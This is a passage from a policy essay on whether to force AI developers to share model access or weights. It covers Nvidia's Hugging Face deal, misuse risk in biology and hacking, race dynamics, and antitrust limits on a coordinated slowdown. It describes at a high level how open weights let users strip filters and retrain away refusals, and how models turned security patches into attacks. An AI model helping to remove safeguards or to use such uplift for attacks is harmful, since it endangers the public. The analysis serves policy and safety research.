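This helps to explain why Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, supports open weights. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million (Estrada, 2026), which suggests that Nvidia wants the site's position more than its income. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

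An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) expects that more competition among models and cloud companies would shift value to chips, and mainly to Nvidia. Calcalist's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* notes that some of Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips. Nvidia therefore also has a defensive reason to want many smaller customers who can't.

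Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still favour its own products, for example by making a model easiest to launch on Nvidia hardware. Forkast reports that Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia earlier in the year because it didn't want a single dominant investor.

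Ten civil society organisations have asked European competition authorities to investigate Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face. According to Bologa, they warn that Europe could replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on one company's chips. The EU may struggle to review the deal because Hugging Face's revenue is below the usual threshold, and Nvidia is already challenging in court an earlier review involving a small company.

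The danger to developers is real but limited, because models on Hugging Face are easy to copy and another site could host them if Nvidia treated users badly. The larger problem for competition policy is that forcing developers to publish their models could weaken three companies that compete with one another and strengthen Nvidia, which has few competitors and whose chips nobody can copy.

### Would anyone still pay to train a model?

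The main economic objection is that developers won't spend billions of dollars on a model that competitors can sell the next day. In an example with invented numbers, a model costs $5 billion to train and stays useful for a year. It earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a competitor matches it, and $0.1 billion a month afterwards. Without a mandate, open-weight competitors catch up in six months.

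| When the developer must publish | Earnings over the year | Profit after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $6.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| On the first day | $1.2 billion | −$3.8 billion |
| After three months | $3.9 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| After six months | $6.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Delayed release is the simplest reply to the objection, but only a narrow range of delays would help competitors and still make training worthwhile. In this example, the developer needs a little over four months to recover its costs. After six months, competitors have models just as good, so publication gives them almost nothing. A regulator would have to find the right range for each new generation of models, and that range would change with training costs and the time competitors need to catch up.

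The example probably exaggerates the damage from competition, since Anthropic and OpenAI have kept most of their customers despite good open models. Customers also pay for reliability, support and familiar tools. Those advantages might survive a mandate, although they would be worth less if every host sold the same model.

The government could also compensate the developer for its loss, which in the example would be $3.8 billion if the model were published immediately. But officials would have to estimate what the model would have earned, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate. AT&T's compulsory patent licences avoided part of this problem because they were free only for existing patents. That approach suits AI poorly because a model loses most of its commercial value within a year or so.

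The government could fund open models itself instead of compelling developers to release theirs. It would have to keep paying, because each generation costs more than the last. Private funding for open models may also be fragile. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to have funding difficulties before their closed competitors do.

Gold sees the weaker incentive as an advantage, because he wants frontier development to slow down. But his rule exempts models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could keep its best model private and sell the software or research that model produces. Outsiders would then have less access to the best models than they have now.

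### What nobody can undo

When export controls restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, the company could withdraw them from public access, but no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. AISI points out that no one can monitor the private systems that run those weights either.

Anyone running the weights can leave out the filters that a hosted service applies and retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a user could make. It concludes that developers have to assess the version they publish and every version that others might plausibly create.

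A safety test before release measures what people know how to do with the model at the time. Someone may find a better way to use the model two years after the weights are released, when its developer can no longer respond.

### Marginal risk in biology

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). That version was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models.

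OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) justifies the release on the grounds that, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the best models were within five points of human experts. Bengio and colleagues' warning about judging one release at a time applies here.

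Scores don't show whether a person could do more harm with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

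Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, a large effect in either direction is still possible. The 95% range runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI tended to get further through each task, however. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

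Part of the reason for the weak result may no longer apply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Lack of hands-on skill is still a barrier, but bad advice is becoming less of one.

AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

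Larger trials haven't settled the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 527 teams played attackers, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The help from AI was below the study's threshold for concern overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biology was the least worrying area. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

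These human trials measure the effect of AI but not how much risk releasing weights would add. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models' safeguards stop so few people, removing them adds less risk than it seems. This argument weakens as providers improve their safeguards, because the improvements protect only hosted models.

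In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection made a more relevant comparison, testing whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing open-weight model Kimi K3 did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). But the trial was small, covered one virus and had no statistically significant result, so it can't rule out a meaningful increase in risk.

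### Marginal risk and defence in hacking

The evidence on hacking is more direct, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself while researchers watch. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. One simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The networks had no active defenders, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

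AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. But the fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

Forcing closed developers to publish model weights immediately would remove the time to prepare before open models catch up. This could matter most for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which made a large jump in hacking ability. AISI says open models may or may not match that jump on the usual schedule.

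Defenders also benefit from open weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and the supplier can't change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine the weights to learn why a model behaves as it does. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

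Each claim is plausible for a different kind of defender. A software company can fix a flaw once for all its users, while a hospital with old equipment may wait months to install the fix. Both can already use open models without a mandate, and vetted defenders can often reach the best closed models through an API.

### A break-even example

Whether compulsory release is worthwhile depends on whether a fairly certain, moderate gain outweighs a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose that publishing a new frontier model would save its customers $20 billion a year, about a ninth of what businesses now spend on AI. Open competitors would match the model in six months anyway, so the mandate would account for only $10 billion of savings. Suppose also that the worst misuse of the model, such as a deliberately caused pandemic, would do $10 trillion of damage.

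If q is the added chance of that disaster, release breaks even when:

$$q=\frac{\$10\ \text{billion}}{\$10{,}000\ \text{billion}}=0.1\%$$

Release is worthwhile if the added chance is less than 1 in 1,000. The table assumes that it is 1 in 500 and that the added risk builds up evenly until open competitors have the same dangerous capability.

| Rule | Savings | Added chance of disaster | Expected damage | Net result |
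|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | $10 billion | 0.20% | $20 billion | −$10 billion |
| Three-month delay, defenders do nothing | $5 billion | 0.10% | $10 billion | −$5 billion |
| Three-month delay, defenders cut the remaining risk by 80% | $5 billion | 0.02% | $2 billion | +$3 billion |
| Six-month delay | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Immediate release, but only below a capability limit | $6 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion | +$5 billion |

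Delaying release reduces the savings and the risk in equal proportion by itself, so it turns a bad policy into a good one only if defenders use the time. They are more likely to manage this for software flaws, which companies can fix in weeks, than for pathogens, which may require new vaccines. The capability limit does best here because it is assumed to keep 60% of the savings and remove 95% of the risk. If dangerous and useful abilities are hard to separate, a limit strict enough to remove most of the danger will also exclude most of the models that customers want.

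The result changes if open competitors would never have published the dangerous capability, perhaps because they filter their training data. Copies of the model then add risk for many years, long after its commercial advantage has gone. A three-month delay would be worse than immediate release, because it would give up half the savings and avoid almost none of the risk, for a net loss of about $15 billion.

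Nobody knows the real probability to within a factor of ten, and that uncertainty is large enough to reverse any of these results. It favours waiting, because a government can order the release of weights later but can't reverse a release. But if every model turned out to be harmless, waiting would have made customers pay too much without making anyone safer.

### Delayed, capped and vetted release

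Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so releasing weights after a one-year delay would do little for competition, because competitors could already download better models. It could still help researchers, who want to study how a leading model worked even after it is obsolete. A delay of three or four months would help competitors more but give defenders less time to prepare.

A fixed delay is also the same length for ordinary and dangerous models. A better rule might start the delay only after the developer has shared its test results with defenders, and let a regulator extend it if an important flaw remains unfixed.

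A mandate to release only models below a capability threshold would depend on reliable tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would require developers to test what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers normally hope to show that a model is safe so they can sell it, but under a mandate, a developer that wanted to avoid publishing a model would hope to show that it is dangerous. An independent body would therefore have to run the tests. Any model found too dangerous to publish should also face stricter rules as a hosted service, because otherwise a high danger score would protect its developer from competition.

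The size limit in *Position* is easier to check because a regulator can count a model's parameters. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so the limit would need regular revision to keep out dangerous capabilities.

The third option is to license the weights to vetted companies, which must then protect them from theft. Each additional holder raises the risk that someone steals the weights. If each holder has a 2% chance of a theft in any year, adding ten licensees raises the annual chance of at least one theft from 2% to about 20%. A single theft can have the same consequences as publication if the thief posts the weights online.

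Strict security requirements would lower that risk but exclude many of the small companies the mandate is meant to help. Large cloud companies would qualify most easily. Customers could then choose between several hosts for the same model, which should lower its price, but much of the developers' market power might pass to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A regulator could instead let smaller licensees run the model in a few secure data centres without holding a copy. They could set their own prices and adapt the model for their customers, while each data centre's operator kept records of how the model was used and could shut it down. This would give competitors more independence than an ordinary API and leave far fewer copies to guard, but licensees would still have to pay whoever owned the chips.

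## Would an AI industry with more competitors be safer?

If an access mandate let several more companies build models as good as the leaders', AI could become more dangerous, because a company that fears losing a race has a reason to cut its testing short. But an industry with one or two suppliers has its own dangers, because a fault in one model reaches a large share of users at once and few outsiders can challenge the people in charge.

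### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
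4. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, which is decisive if μ is 1 but much less so if μ is 5.

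In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}\quad\text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

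A single team would take every precaution. With e and μ both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 20%, so the chance is 80%. The first competitor therefore adds the most risk, while going from three teams to five raises it only from 67% to 80%. The inputs are invented, so the direction of these results matters more than the numbers.

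If both teams in the two-team race agreed to take full precautions, each would have a 50% chance of building a safe AI first, instead of 25%. But if one secretly lowered its safety to 80%, its own chance would rise to about 54% and its rival's would fall to 32%. An agreement therefore needs someone to check that the teams keep to it.

The effect of adding teams can disappear or reverse under other assumptions. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams and with five, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

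| What each team knows | Skill matters little, high enmity (μ = 1, e = 1) | Skill matters a lot, lower enmity (μ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% → 80% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% → 83% | 3.0% → 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 67% → 83% | 9.7% → 21.9% |

More teams reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. AI developers can see each other's public test scores, but not their unreleased models, so the bottom row is probably closer to reality.

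In that row, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 80%. If a mandate let the second team close the gap to 0.1, the leader would choose 20%. Sharing technology could therefore make the race more dangerous even without adding competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also list shared technology among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, but they mean sharing between willing partners. A company forced by a court order to supply its rival may not trust that rival any more than before.

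The model leaves out much of the real industry. It has a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and the lead changes hands. It also has no regulator and no customers who might leave after an accident.

### What competition has done to safety so far

Competition has already weakened some developers' precautions. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had once given staff and outside testers months to check new models for dangers but now gave them days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That month, it also revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

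In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to keep such commitments on its own while competitors raced ahead. This is the most direct evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments, because the company named competition as a reason for the change.

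Employees describe the same pressure. By late July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the petition acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

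Competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

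Amodei has a stake in this account being believed and gives no figures to support it. The mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see, but less so for a test that a company quietly shortens, since nobody outside the company would know to object.

All of these cases come from an industry that three companies dominate. They show that a few strong rivals are enough to put safety under pressure, but not how much worse the pressure would be with ten.

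### How concentration adds risk

If many organisations use the same model, they can make the same mistake about the same person. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) summarises a 2023 discussion among 27 scholars and digital rights advocates, who called this an algorithmic monoculture. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and each applicant tries five employers. If the employers' systems make independent mistakes, only 1 good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If all five use the same model and it treats an applicant the same way each time, 1 good applicant in 10 is rejected by all five.

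More developers would help only if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether models do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A mandate that gave newcomers the leader's training data or weights would probably make their models more alike, so the market would look more diverse than it was.

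Competitors are more useful when a service stops working. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, their users could turn to OpenAI or Google. Participants in Friedl and Nicholas's discussion worried that too much would depend on each point of failure in a highly concentrated market.

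Outside checks on the largest developers are weak because they depend heavily on the developers' consent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. This is a stronger check than testing a finished model, but Anthropic adopted it voluntarily. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Concentration can weaken outside checks further, because an evaluator with only three possible clients has a lot to lose by offending one.

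The largest companies also have the money and expertise to influence the rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) finds that five large companies disagree about whether the government should review models before release. That disagreement gives legislators competing sources of advice, which they would lose if one company dominated.

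Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI market with only a few sellers harms national security and politics as well as the economy. They recommend setting rules in advance over bringing antitrust cases after the damage is done. Their argument about power is hard to test, but recent events give it some support. Within a single day in September 2026, the heads of four companies publicly endorsed slowing the industry. That could be good for safety, but it also shows how few people can decide how quickly the technology develops.

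### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

If competitors agree to slow down, they raise an antitrust problem, because companies that agree to release products later are limiting what customers can buy. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (June 2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

Amodei made the request more specific on 12 September. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Huamani, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman supported common federal safety requirements but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption.

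Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

A 1978 Supreme Court case suggests that safety alone would be a weak antitrust defence. An engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The court rejected that argument because antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can make that judgment. EU law is somewhat more flexible because it can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress if customers share the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough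 competition remains. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) suggests ways for developers to cooperate within those rules.

US officials were suspicious of the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration said the companies wanted a barrier to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already said publicly on 15 September that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", though he described this as his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

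European leaders have supported both competition in AI and a slowdown in its development. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust enforcer sees competition as a protection against the dangers of AI. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that Ribera, the competition commissioner, also warned about concentrated economic power on 14 September and defended EU rules as a way to find problems quickly. Two days later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, 2026). These positions are compatible if public authorities set the pace of development and companies continue to compete within that limit.

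Smaller developers have objected to the leading developers' influence over the rules. Pielemeier and colleagues cite the Canadian developer Cohere as an example, which asked in a post who gets to define the rules for AI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

Part of the disagreement is about how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies can share a good deal of safety information without agreeing to slow down. An article in Lawfare, for instance, suggests joint safety tests and says developers would still compete. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues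 that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether companies needed an exemption at all.

The race model is a reason for developers to be careful even in conversations with each other. If two teams in its high-enmity case learn their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Developers could reduce this danger by discussing faults and safeguards without revealing how close they are to their next model.

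A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also let elected officials, rather than the companies, decide how much progress to give up. Amodei's November essay proposes such limits.

### Is it easier to regulate five developers or fifty?

Five developers are much easier to supervise closely than fifty. If each needs ten embedded evaluators, fifty developers need 500 evaluators instead of 50, and few people have the skills. A single failure may also be enough to cause a disaster. If each developer has a 2% chance of seriously breaking the rules in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty.

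The calculation treats all developers as equally dangerous, which exaggerates the problem. A regulator can concentrate on the few companies whose models have the most dangerous capabilities and check the rest lightly. How hard supervision is therefore depends on what an access mandate shares. API access might create hundreds of new applications, but the regulator could still supervise the models in one place, whereas licensing the weights to fifty companies would require it to supervise the models at all fifty.

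A regulator that supervises only one developer has nobody to compare it with, so it can't easily check the company's claims that a test is too expensive or a risk unavoidable. It may also hesitate to block a model that half the economy depends on. With five developers, the regulator can compare their safeguards, and customers can switch if it orders a model off the market.

Having only a few firms to regulate doesn't guarantee compliance either. Five UK banks missed the Open Banking deadline. Between three and ten frontier developers may be the easiest number to oversee, but this is a judgment that no study has established.

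### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

Safety rules can raise concentration because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose that tests, audits and legal advice cost $50 million a year. That would add about 1.3% to the cost of a $3.8 billion frontier training run, but it is over 600 times the $76,000 cost of training a small research model.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, calls this regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competition. It compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations when Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

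Regulation can increase market concentration, as the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, did. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

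The five companies that Pielemeier and colleagues studied propose rules that would affect newcomers differently.

| Company | Proposed control | What a new frontier developer would face |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block a release | Delay, and possibly a refusal |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses models for use and data centres for training | Two licences before it can earn anything |
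| Google | Developers certify major new models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Standards from a body that its competitors help to fund |
| OpenAI | An existing government centre becomes the main tester; no position on blocking | Tests and independent audits |
| Meta | No review before release; developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff | Little delay, but a loss of staff time that a large company can more easily afford |

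A size threshold would exempt most small developers from compulsory testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring tests only for frontier models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A company that can pay for such a model can probably pay for the tests, so chips would remain a much larger barrier than regulation. But the threshold would miss some dangerous models, because distillation can give a model advanced skills with far less compute. The government could also pay for the tests, or let a newcomer that builds on a licensed model reuse that model's safety assessment and test only its own changes.

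A speed limit could even help companies that are behind. If it applied only to the leading developers, the best open-weight models would have time to catch up. The leaders would then have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to extend the limit to everyone. A regulator could address the safety reason without serving the commercial one by slowing any model that reached a dangerous level of capability, whoever built it. Weaker competitors would be free to improve until their models reached that level.
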